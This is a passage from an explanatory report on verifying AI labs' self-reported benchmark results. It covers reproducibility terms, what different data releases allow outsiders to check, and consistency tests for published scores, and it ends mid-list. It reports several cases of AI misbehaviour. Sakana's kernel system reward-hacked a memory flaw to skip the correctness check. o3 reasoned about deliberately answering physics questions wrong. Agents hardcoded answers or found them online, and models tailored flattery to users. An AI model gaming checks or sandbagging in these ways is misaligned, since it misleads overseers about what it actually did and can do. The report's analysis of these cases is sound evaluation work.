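# Checking AI research findings when the raw data are not released

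## Self-reported findings and the data behind them

A self-reported finding is a result whose only evidence is the account of the party that produced it. Such findings are common in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and research groups publish a model's test score, a trend over several years, or a conclusion that a model is safe to release, but often withhold the raw data, the records from which they computed the result. Other researchers, customers and governments then have to decide how far to rely on a result they cannot recompute. Medicine and other sciences have faced this problem for longer, and much of the vocabulary used to describe it comes from them.

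A lab might announce that its new model scores 72% on a test of 500 questions, and release nothing else. That is a claim that the model got 360 questions right. The claim is ordinary and may well be accurate, but the lab made many choices to reach that figure, and most of them left a record.

The test consists of 500 *items*, each a question with a reference answer that the lab uses to mark the model's response. The model receives each question in a *prompt*, the whole input text, which may also include instructions, worked examples or a request to reason at length before answering. The lab sends the prompt to a *snapshot*, one fixed version of the model, identified so that others can test the same one. A product name doesn't reliably identify a snapshot, because a company can change the model without changing the name.

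The *harness* is the software that runs the test. It gives the model the items and any tools the lab allows, such as a calculator or a place to run code. Its settings also matter, such as how many attempts the model gets at each question and how long it may work. Every run leaves a *transcript*, the full record of what the model received, produced and did. The harness, a person or a second model then uses the transcript to assign a *grade*. The 500 grades are the item-level results, and the 72% is their average.

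The lab may also have discarded runs before publishing its figure. It may have run the test several times while fixing bugs in the harness, or tried several variants of the model. Some reasons for dropping a run are innocent, such as a server crash. But publishing the best of several runs or variants without reporting the others is hidden selection, and a reader of the announcement cannot tell whether it happened.

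*Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format and public repository for evaluation results. Each entry covers one run, with separate blocks for the model, the configuration and the results. An optional companion file can hold the prompt, output, reference answer and score for every question. One field records how the tester accessed the model, because the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) can produce different results when different providers serve them. Another records whether the contributor ran the evaluation or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard. The 72% would be entered as a copied score, with most fields blank and no companion file. Even a complete entry would not show how many other runs there were.

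### Reproduction, replication and audit

*Reproduction* means getting the same result again from the original data and code. In the simplest case, an outsider averages the lab's 500 grades. A more demanding reproduction reruns the lab's harness and items on the same snapshot. *Replication* means testing the same claim with newly gathered data, for example by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing how the model does on them. In an *audit*, someone who did not make the claim examines the records behind it. An auditor might read the transcripts to see whether the model earned its grades, perhaps under a promise of confidentiality. *Verifiability* is how far people other than the authors can test a claim with the material they have. It depends on what the lab released, so the 72% may be exactly right and still be very hard for others to test.

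Researchers have used "reproduction" and "replication" in opposite senses. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces how this happened. The phrase "reproducible research" goes back to Jon Claerbout's geophysics group at Stanford, which in 1992 described a way to prepare an article so that a colleague could rebuild its figures with a single command. In 2006 Peng and colleagues, writing about epidemiology, used "replication" for an independent study with its own data. In 2009 Drummond swapped the two terms in a machine-learning workshop paper, justifying the change only by saying it seemed reasonable, and other authors followed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted the swapped senses for the badges it puts on papers.

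ACM has since swapped them back to match the usage of other fields, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A "replicated" badge from early 2020 therefore means the same as a "reproduced" badge from later that year. The rest of this report uses the definitions above, which agree with ACM's current usage and with the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019).

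The National Academies committee also broke the problem into plainer questions: whether researchers present their data and analysis clearly enough for others to check, whether the data support the result, whether the result recurs when someone redoes the study, and whether it holds in other settings. Nobody outside the lab can check whether the data support the 72% result, because they have no data to look at, but anyone who can use the model can test whether it does about as well on similar questions. Epidemiologists often face the reverse problem. Barba recounts that Peng and colleagues recommended reproduction as an attainable minimum because a new study is expensive and sometimes impossible, for instance when the data come from an outbreak that is over.

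Researchers disagree about how much a reproduction is worth. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, argued that repeating an experiment raises confidence in its result but adds no evidence for the hypothesis being tested, which requires new and different experiments. Gundersen saw little value in a second team running the same program on the same hardware, since only the people running it have changed. Donoho and colleagues had taken the opposite view in 2009, in a passage that Barba quotes. They argued that when two teams write their own software and get different answers, they can find the cause only by comparing code and data in detail, so both need to have kept their work in reproducible form.

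Both points seem right, but they address different doubts. New questions would test whether the model is good at mathematics, law, or whatever subject the 500 questions cover. Checking that it got 360 of them right requires the original records, and that score is still in doubt when the finding is self-reported.

### Gundersen's scheme

Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also proposed sorting reproducibility studies into four types, based on the material that the original team shared. The last column of the table applies these types to the 72%.

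| Type | What the original team shared | What an outsider would have for the 72% |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | Text only | The announcement, and any account of the method |
| R2 Code | Text and code | The harness as well, without the items or transcripts |
| R3 Data | Text and data | The items, transcripts and grades, without the harness |
| R4 Experiment | Text, code and data | All of these |

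The lab in the example has given outsiders only a description of its work (R1), and a poor one, since it leaves out even the prompts and settings.

A second scale in Gundersen's paper measures how closely a new attempt matches the old one. Suppose the lab had also concluded that its model beats a rival that scores 65% on the same test. If an outsider reruns the experiment and gets the same 500 answers, the experiment is "outcome reproducible". If some answers differ but the same comparison of averages still puts the model ahead, it is "analysis reproducible". If the outsider analyses the answers differently and still reaches the lab's conclusion, it is "interpretation reproducible".

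The looser matches matter in AI because exact agreement is hard to get. Different hardware, software versions or random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) can change the results of the same experiment. Gundersen pointed out that if the original team doesn't release its outputs, nobody else can establish the closest match, because they have nothing to compare their own outputs with.

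*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) links R1 with weak reproducibility but strong generalizability, and R4 with the reverse. The reasoning is that an R1 team, which starts from a description alone, must write its own code and gather its own data. If it still reaches the same conclusion, that conclusion evidently did not depend on a quirk of the original program or dataset.

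This is a poor argument for withholding anything, because a team with the full package can always ignore part of it, or change one component at a time and see whether the conclusion still holds. If a team has only the description and fails to reproduce the result, it cannot easily tell whether the claim is false or the description of the method is incomplete. Tian and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tried to reproduce the results of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for playing Go and other board games. Gundersen reports that details missing from the first paper hindered them.

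Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 highly cited AI papers in a later study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They had far more success reproducing papers that came with both code and data than those that came with data alone. They warned that outsiders might find it almost impossible to reproduce experiments on large language models whose developers release neither code nor training data.

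Such models also don't quite fit the scheme, because Gundersen treats the system under test as part of the code. A lab could publish its items, harness and every transcript but withhold the weights. Outsiders could then fully check the grading and the arithmetic, but they could rerun the test only while the company still offered the same snapshot.

Sharing test items can make later scores misleading, a risk that sharing code usually does not carry. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and test questions posted there can end up in the training data. The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data is called *contamination*. A contaminated model may score well because the answers were in its training data, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same difficulty. The usual defence is a *held-out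 test set*, a set of items that the developer keeps out of training. In older machine-learning practice, setting aside part of a dataset was enough. With models trained on web text, test makers often have to keep the items unpublished as well, which protects the test but withholds some of what an outsider would need to check a score.

### How AI results reach the public

Barba quotes Buckheit and Donoho's paraphrase of Claerbout's complaint that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship". On this view, the scholarship is the full set of software and instructions that generated the figures. The complaint was a deliberate exaggeration about journal articles, but it describes a company's launch post more accurately.

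Large technology companies have published a lot of AI research in journals and at conferences, but results about the newest commercial models now mostly appear in the companies' own blog posts, technical reports and system cards. A system card, which a developer issues with a model, describes the developer's own tests of the model's abilities and risks. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, for example, it published test scores in a technical report with a system card attached, but withheld the model's size and the make-up of its training data.

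Several researchers explained the shift to *China Science Daily* in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"; 许, 2026). Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas contrasted AI companies, which gain little by disclosing a technical advance, with pharmaceutical companies, whose patents can protect a published discovery. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gave the standard example. Google published the architecture behind today's large language models in 2017, and although it had patented parts of the technology, nobody paid Google for it. Peer review can also take months or years, and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, said that start-ups work to much shorter timelines.

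A study by John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and colleagues prompted the article. They posted it as a preprint, a paper that has not yet gone through peer review. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that had existed at some time between 1998 and 2025. They kept publications with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, as a sign that the company had done a substantial share of the work. That left 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints.

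More than half of the companies had no qualifying papers, and all the companies together accounted for about 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

Ioannidis asked how else anyone could judge whether the companies' statements were true and reproducible. In 2015 he had pointed out the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, the blood-testing start-up that later turned out to have falsified data. An earlier study of healthcare start-ups raised a similar concern. Its authors, quoted by Healthcare Dive, argued that showing data confidentially to investors or regulators did not replace open scrutiny by scientists.

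But Theranos is a single case, and a company with no papers may have nothing to hide. Many of the 317 probably build products on other companies' models and do little research of their own. The definition also leaves out publicly traded companies such as Microsoft, which publish many papers. The figures for OpenAI are stronger evidence than the headline, because OpenAI plainly does a lot of research.

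Ghosh raised a more basic objection, which 许 also reports. Many AI companies prefer to publish through blog posts and technical reports, but the study did not track these or the code and datasets released with them. For Ghosh, what matters is whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to verify the result and build on it, not whether it publishes in a journal or on a blog. By that standard, the count of papers can overstate or understate how much of the research others can verify, because the study selected papers by who wrote them, regardless of whether they released their data. A blog post that comes with its harness and item-level results is easier to check than a journal article without them, and publishing the bare 72% in a journal would not make it any easier to check.

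## What can and cannot be checked, by kind of claim and by what was released

What a lab must release to meet Ghosh's standard depends on what it claims. If it has found a proof, publishing the proof is enough. But a lab that reports a score of 72% for its model can only support that figure by publishing the records of 500 separate answers.

### Claims that carry their own evidence

An existence claim is a claim that something exists, such as a proof of a theorem, a program that does a particular job, or an input that makes a model misbehave. Researchers can publish the thing itself, and then it hardly matters how they found it or whether anyone trusts them.

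On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both the original and a later version of 76,000 lines. They did not need Claude's transcripts or a count of its failed attempts. People checking the Lean proof only have to make sure that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no extra assumptions.

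The Lean proof establishes the mathematical result, but not every claim about how it was found. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). That may well be accurate, but it can't be checked from the Lean code.

Claims about programs can also be checked by running the programs, though less reliably, because a program can pass a test without doing its job. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that uses language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic of neural networks on Nvidia's graphics chips. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported kernels up to 381 times faster than PyTorch, the standard software library for this work, but the median speed-up over all 250 tasks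 was 1.34 times. They also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels with the reference code, timing data and error messages.

Import AI (2025), a newsletter, recounts that one Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that Sakana's system had cheated. By February 24 Sakana had admitted this and apologised, in a statement that *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reproduces. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

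*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, updates the set of tasks that Sakana had used and lists one such trick as common. The kernel allocates memory for its output and gets the block where the harness has just left the correct answer. The harness then compares the correct answer with itself and passes the kernel, which is extremely fast because it computes nothing. This is usually called reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as converging on an unintended solution that earns a high reward.

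Sakana then built a stricter harness. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a revised system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the old tasks. Excluding the tasks with exploitable flaws lowered the average to 1.49, which removed more than three quarters of the apparent gain over PyTorch. Some kernels that exploited these flaws had seemed 50 to 120 times faster than the code they replaced.

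Sakana's archive of kernels stayed useful after its headline claim was discredited. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), another team compared its own kernels with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, the team took Sakana's fastest kernel marked correct, reviewed its code for cheating, and moved down the list until one passed. The team did not run Sakana's kernels, so it could judge whether each one performed the required computation but had to take the reported speed-ups on trust. If Sakana had published only the figure of 381, outsiders could have done little more than call it implausible.

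### Claims that rest on records

Most statements about AI models are of other kinds. A *rate* claim, like the 72%, is about how often something happens, and a single transcript can't prove or disprove it. The rate depends on what the lab counted as an attempt, what it counted as a success and which attempts it left out.

A *comparison* needs two measurements made in the same way. This is hard when the claim is that a particular change improved a model, because developers usually change many things at once. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined the technical reports of 40 open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. It found 73 claims of a new architecture or training method in 28 of the reports. To support such a claim, a developer has to compare models with and without the new part. The paper points out that an untested claim may still be true. But outsiders can't easily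 make the missing comparison, even with the finished weights, because they would have to train a second model.

Safety reports often claim that something is absent, for instance that testers found no dangerous capability. Failed attempts can't prove such a claim, though one counterexample can refute it, so its weight depends on how hard the testers looked. Readers need to know the number of runs to work out how often a behaviour could still occur if it never appeared in testing. If a model never produces the dangerous behaviour in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. After 1,000 such runs, the limit is about 0.3%.

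The failures may also have nothing to do with ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from published tests. Some models refused the task, and the harness scored the refusal as a failure. Others lacked a tool they needed. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would count against it: "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Readers can't distinguish these cases from inability if they have only a table of passes and failures.

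A *process* claim is about how a result came about, for example that the AI did most of the work or doubled a team's speed. Mossel (2026) argued in *The Refutability Gap* that nobody can evaluate a claim of improved efficiency without access to all the attempts, including the failures. Suppose a group reports that a model solved an open problem in three hours. If the model spent three hours on each of 40 problems and solved only this one, the solution took 120 hours of computing, plus the time experts spent reading 39 wrong answers. A claimed speed-up also implies a comparison with what the same researchers would have achieved without the AI, which reports seldom include.

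Mossel asked for transcripts as well, because without them readers can't tell how much of a discovery the scientists supplied in their prompts. The transcript of a single chat may not be enough, since many models carry over summaries of earlier chats. Novelty is also hard to check, because the training data may contain the idea in other words or another language, and outsiders can't search that data.

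Mossel concluded that many reports of machine reasoning fail Karl Popper's test that a scientific statement must be refutable. That seems too strong. A lab that kept its logs could discover that its claimed speed-up was false, so the claim is refutable. Outsiders lack the material to refute it, which is a problem of verifiability. Mossel's remedy is also very demanding. It requires a public training algorithm, searchable public training data, a public model and full transcripts. These conditions suit claims about how a model reasons, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be checked without any of them.

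Announcements often combine several kinds of claim. "Our model solved a famous problem on its own in a day" contains an existence claim, which anyone can check if the lab publishes the solution, and a process claim, which may be uncheckable. A correct solution does not show that the model worked alone or that it took a day.

### A ladder of release

The faults an outsider can find in a rate claim like the 72% depend on what the lab releases. The table runs from the least released to the most, and each row assumes the lab has also released everything in the rows above it.

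| What the lab releases | Faults that outsiders can now find | Faults that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Headline only | An impossible figure | Nearly everything, including invention |
| Method | An unusual or unfair set-up, if the lab describes it accurately | Arithmetic errors, wrong grades, cheating, invention |
| Item-level results | Arithmetic errors, and a lead that chance could explain | Wrong grades, cheating, discarded runs |
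| Transcripts | Many wrong grades, cheating by the model, refusals counted as failures | Discarded runs, most contamination, a careful forgery |
| Items and harness | Flawed questions, bugs in the grading code, answers posted online | Discarded runs, and invention if nobody else can run the model |
| Model access | Invented or inflated scores, some contamination | Discarded runs and variants, unannounced changes to the model |

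Labs don't have to release things in this order. Many commercial models are available to any paying customer, though their developers have published little more than headline scores.

If a lab releases only a headline score of 72% on 500 questions, a reader can confirm that the score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, 360. A miscounted or invented score of 72% would also pass this check.

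With a description of the method, a reader at least knows which tools and settings the lab used. These choices can change the results, so two labs can test the same model on the same benchmark and honestly report different scores. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, measured this effect for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. They varied the scaffold, the part of the harness that supplies a model's prompts and tools. On a test of reproducing scientific papers, a scaffold written for that test beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons, and on a set of software repairs a specialised scaffold won 11 of 12. In 21 of 36 cases, settings that made models reason for longer did not improve accuracy.

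The description is still the lab's own account, and it can be wrong even if no one lied. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, a self-audit from September 2026, re-examines seven claims and assumptions from the researchers' own study of how consistently language models identify the parts of a prompt. Only one remained strongly supported. The researchers found every failure without gathering new data, but an outsider with only their methods section could not have done so. The paper therefore recommends that researchers run a comparison to show that a choice made no difference, instead of asserting it.

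### Item-level results and the gap between two models

The 500 grades let an outsider catch slips in the arithmetic, but the larger benefit comes when the lab compares its model with another.

Suppose a rival scores 68% (340 right) on the same 500 questions, and the lab announces a four-point lead. The lead might just reflect which questions happened to be on the test. The standard error of the gap measures how much the gap would typically vary if the lab drew 500 new questions of the same kind. As a rule of thumb, a gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance.

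Both models answered the same questions, so their scores aren't independent samples, and the gap between them comes entirely from questions that only one model got right. A reader who has only the two percentages will probably treat them as independent anyway. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.72 × 0.28/500 + 0.68 × 0.32/500), or about 2.9 points, and the four-point gap is only 1.4 times as large.

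The gap is (*b* − *c*)/500, where *b* is the number of items that only the lab's model got right and *c* is the number that only the rival got right. Its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/500)/500. The difference *b* − *c* can be calculated from the published scores and is 20, but the number of disagreements, *b* + *c*, can't be.

| Case | Only the lab's model right | Only the rival right | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the lead (points) |
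|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent | unknown | unknown | 2.9 | −1.7 to 9.7 |
| 70 disagreements | 45 | 25 | 1.7 | 0.7 to 7.3 |
| 220 disagreements | 120 | 100 | 3.0 | −1.8 to 9.8 |

With 70 disagreements, the lead is 2.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 45 to 25 only about one time in fifty. With 220, chance could easily produce the same lead. The headline result is 72% against 68% in both cases, so a reader needs the item-level results to tell them apart.

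The two scores are consistent with anywhere from 20 to 300 disagreements between the models, so the standard error of the difference could be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.5 points. If one model's success on a question were unrelated to the other's, they would disagree on about 210 questions. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so the true number is often lower, and the formula that assumes independence then overstates the standard error. A lab that won't release its grades could still publish the two disagreement counts, *b* and *c*, though readers would have to trust them.

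None of this shows whether the grades are right. A string of 500 ones and zeros is also easy to invent, and it would not reveal hidden selection.

### What transcripts add

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks in 21,730 runs, for about $40,000, and released every log. They searched a portion of the logs with a tool that uses language models to find specified behaviour, then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had come across the answer online, either in the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper. On two scientific benchmarks, agents wrote plausible answers directly into their code to pass the tests. In a simulated airline booking, an agent paid with the wrong credit card.

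They also found a fault in the official code for TAU-bench, another group's customer-service benchmark. The code included a scaffold that showed the model worked examples, some of which were real test questions. They noticed only after they had paid for the runs, and they discarded the results. A leaderboard that kept only scores would have shown no sign of the fault, except perhaps an unusually good result.

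Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that led METR, a group that evaluates AI models, to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. They then studied the airline part of TAU-bench, using logs from 13 models, and judged 25 of its 50 tasks to be faulty. Nine had a reference answer that contradicted the policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The benchmark's strictest measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly five times out of five. Dropping the faulty tasks raised the models' average on this measure from 20.8% to 40.0%.

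That doubling is less dramatic than it looks, because it came from halving the number of tasks. The first figure corresponds to about 10.4 tasks out of 50 and the second to 10 out of 25, so the agents had hardly ever passed the dropped tasks reliably. Kirgis and colleagues had started their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. That is a sensible way to find tasks graded so that right answers fail, but it is less likely to find tasks graded so that wrong answers pass, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

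Models with similar scores also behaved differently in ways that would matter to a company choosing between them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on the strict measure, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly four times as often.

Nobody can read thousands of transcripts, so people delegate the reading to other models, which make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend comparing the models' labels with human judgments on a separate sample. Human judgments can also be unreliable. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) audited nine set-ups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for leaks of test answers. Before discussing their verdicts, the two people doing the coding agreed on whether a leak had actually happened in only four of the nine. They eventually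 confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all through the scaffold or the harness.

Yang and colleagues also did not count missing evidence as evidence that nothing had gone wrong. For each set-up, they asked whether answers could have reached the model through its training data, a search during the test, or the harness. Across the set-ups, they could not rule out any of these 27 routes. The 72% should be treated the same way, so if the lab withholds its transcripts, whether the model cheated should be recorded as unknown.

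Even a full set of transcripts from the published run does not show the lab's other runs. There is seldom reason to suspect forgery, but ruling it out takes a rerun, because a language model can write 500 convincing transcripts at little cost.

### What the test items and harness add

SWE-bench Verified shows how much can be wrong with a test that many experts have already checked. It consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes tests the model has not seen. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and developers then quoted scores on it in most major model launches.

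In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems. The most common flaw was a test that required one specific implementation. In one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the report did not mention.

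The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI had picked because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, which is still about 16% of the full 500. A model that could pass only the other 418 would score at most about 84%, and the best reported score at the time was already 80.9%.

But models were passing some problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks.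 Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

These discoveries depended on different releases. The problems, tests and reference fixes were public, so anyone with enough engineers could have found the broken tests. OpenAI also needed access to the models to test what they had memorized. The clue about `edit_only` came from GPT-5.2's reasoning, and a score would not have revealed it.

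The audit shows that models had seen some of the problems, but it is harder to tell how many points this added to their scores. To estimate this, Yang and colleagues matched benchmark problems with similar bug fixes from the same projects that were not in the benchmark. They gave each model a bug report and asked which files needed changing. GPT-4.1 named a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark problems and 61% of the others. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for this ten-point difference ran from −3 to +23 points, so they called the evidence for memorization inconclusive. The benchmark's curators had also selected problems with clear descriptions, which could explain part of the difference.

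In a smaller exercise, Yang and colleagues entered 40 queries about 20 of the benchmark's tasks into a web search service. For 35 of the queries, one of the first ten results led to the task, and for seven the solution was directly accessible. An agent with web access might do the same search during a test. If outsiders had the lab's 500 questions, they could run this check on them within an afternoon.

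### What access to the model adds

The checks so far all rely on material that the lab chose and prepared. An outsider with access to the model can ask it the same questions again, which is the most direct way to detect an inflated or invented score.

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and claimed it was the best open model in the world. He released the weights and posted benchmark scores that supported the claim. Independent testers ran the weights and got much lower scores. One tester, the company Artificial Analysis, found that the model did worse than Llama 3.1 70B on a standard test of general knowledge. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a version on a private server. That version did better, but the testers could not check which model was answering them. Some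 users suspected it was Anthropic's Claude, which Shumer's partner Sahil Chaudhary denied. In October Chaudhary published a post-mortem and the evaluation code, and reported that a bug in the code had inflated some of the original scores.

The weights alone were enough to show, within days, that the announced scores didn't hold for the model as released, but explaining why required the harness. The private server added little, because a remote user has to take the provider's word for what is running unless a cryptographic proof ties an answer to particular weights. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice, and services that resell access may supply a compressed version.

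How close a rerun should come to the published score depends on whether it uses the same questions. If an outsider puts the same 500 questions to the same model snapshot with the same settings, the two scores should differ only because of randomness in the model's answers, and a large gap needs an explanation. With 500 newly written questions of the same kind, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points. A score of 67% would then be only weak evidence against the claimed 72%. A score of 60% would be hard to explain by chance, but the new questions could be harder, or the old ones could have been in the training data.

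Access to models also expires. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available when queried in August 2026. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) matched the models named in 5,242 biomedical papers with the dates providers withdrew them. It counted a paper as quickly outdated if its model was withdrawn within two years of publication. It gave open-weight models no retirement date, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it.

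### When the rerun uses a newer model

Once the original model snapshot is no longer available, outsiders can only test its successors. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about large language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the effect size across release dates and compared the trend's value at the end of September 2026 with the effect in the original paper.

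Queen and Zou classed 22 of the findings (44%) as expired, which meant that a fifth of the original effect or less remained. Another 17 weakened, eight persisted and three grew stronger. The expired findings were mostly errors that newer models no longer make. In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, the models rarely invented a citation. The effects that grew stronger included models' preference for their own output when they act as judges, and their tendency to tailor praise to what the user seems to want.

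According to Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), the lifetimes averaged about 16 months but varied widely. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers first described this behavior, while a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted for more than three years.

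The 44% is not the share of findings that were false. Walters and Wilder tested a version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5, and their figure still holds for that model, however later models perform. The general lesson that people drew from it, that language models invent more than half of their citations, no longer holds. The 50 findings are also not a random sample, since many of them describe well-known, embarrassing failures that developers had good reason to fix.

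Some of the original effects may nonetheless have been exaggerated, and retesting on new models is a poor way to find out which. When an effect shrinks steadily from older models to newer ones, it is reasonable to think the models changed. If it is missing even from the oldest model tested, either the original report was wrong or the effect had already disappeared. The earliest of the 50 findings date from late 2022, and the earliest models in the retest date from July 2024. For some findings, this leaves more than a year and a half that nobody can now check without the original snapshot or its records.

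A successful retest on later models is more informative than a failed one. If an effect appears again in many later models from several developers, the original finding is much less likely to be a mistake. A failed retest counts against the original finding only to the extent that it was claimed to hold for later models too.

Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives an example of a paper that claimed more than its data supported. In April 2026 the journal *PLOS One* published a study reporting that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain kinds of examination question. All of the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which the authors acknowledged as a limitation in their discussion. If a current model now beats the students on the same examination, the claim about generative AI is wrong, but the result for GPT-4o is as well supported as it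 was before.

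## Checks that need only the published numbers

Readers can check whether a lab's scores are arithmetically possible, even when the lab published only the scores and has since withdrawn the model. Suppose a lab reports 71% on a test of 30 questions, each marked right or wrong. Getting 21 right gives 70.0% and 22 gives 73.3%, so no whole number of correct answers gives 71%.

In *The GRIM Test* (2017), Nick Brown and James Heathers checked whether reported means were possible given the number of participants. They called the check GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Psychologists often collect whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7, so with few participants a mean can take only certain values. Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in psychology journals and could apply the check to 71. At least one mean appeared to be impossible in 36 of those, including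 16 with several such means.

The check gets weaker as the test gets longer, because possible scores on *N* questions are 100/*N* points apart. With 30 questions, only 31 of the 101 whole percentages can occur, so a whole percentage picked at random would fail about 70% of the time. With 500 questions, the spacing is 0.2 points, so every whole percentage is possible, but 72.3% is not, since 361 correct answers give 72.2% and 362 give 72.4%. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions, so any score on it quoted to two decimal places will pass.

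An impossible score means that either the number or the description of the test is wrong. The 71% would be possible if the lab had dropped two faulty questions (20 out of 28 is 71.4%) or averaged over four attempts at each question (85 out of 120 is 70.8%). Both practices are common and harmless, though a lab should mention them. In 2017 critics applied GRIM to papers from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab about prices at a pizza buffet. The papers contained impossible means, so the critics looked further and found misstated sample sizes and miscalculated values.

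### Scores that have to agree with each other

Labs often publish several figures computed from the same answers, and these figures must be consistent with one another. If a 500-question test had 300 questions on mathematics and 200 on law, and the lab reported scores of 80% and 65% on the two parts, the overall score would have to be 74%. A reported overall score of 72% would be inconsistent with those scores, even though 72% is a possible score on 500 questions.

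Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, worked this idea out for programs that sort cases into two classes. A filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot is one example. Suppose a lab tests its filter on 100 dangerous requests (the positives) and 200 harmless ones (the negatives), and reports three scores:

- a sensitivity of 0.90, the share of positives that the filter blocked
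- a specificity of 0.85, the share of negatives that it let through
- an accuracy of 0.91, the share of all requests that it handled correctly

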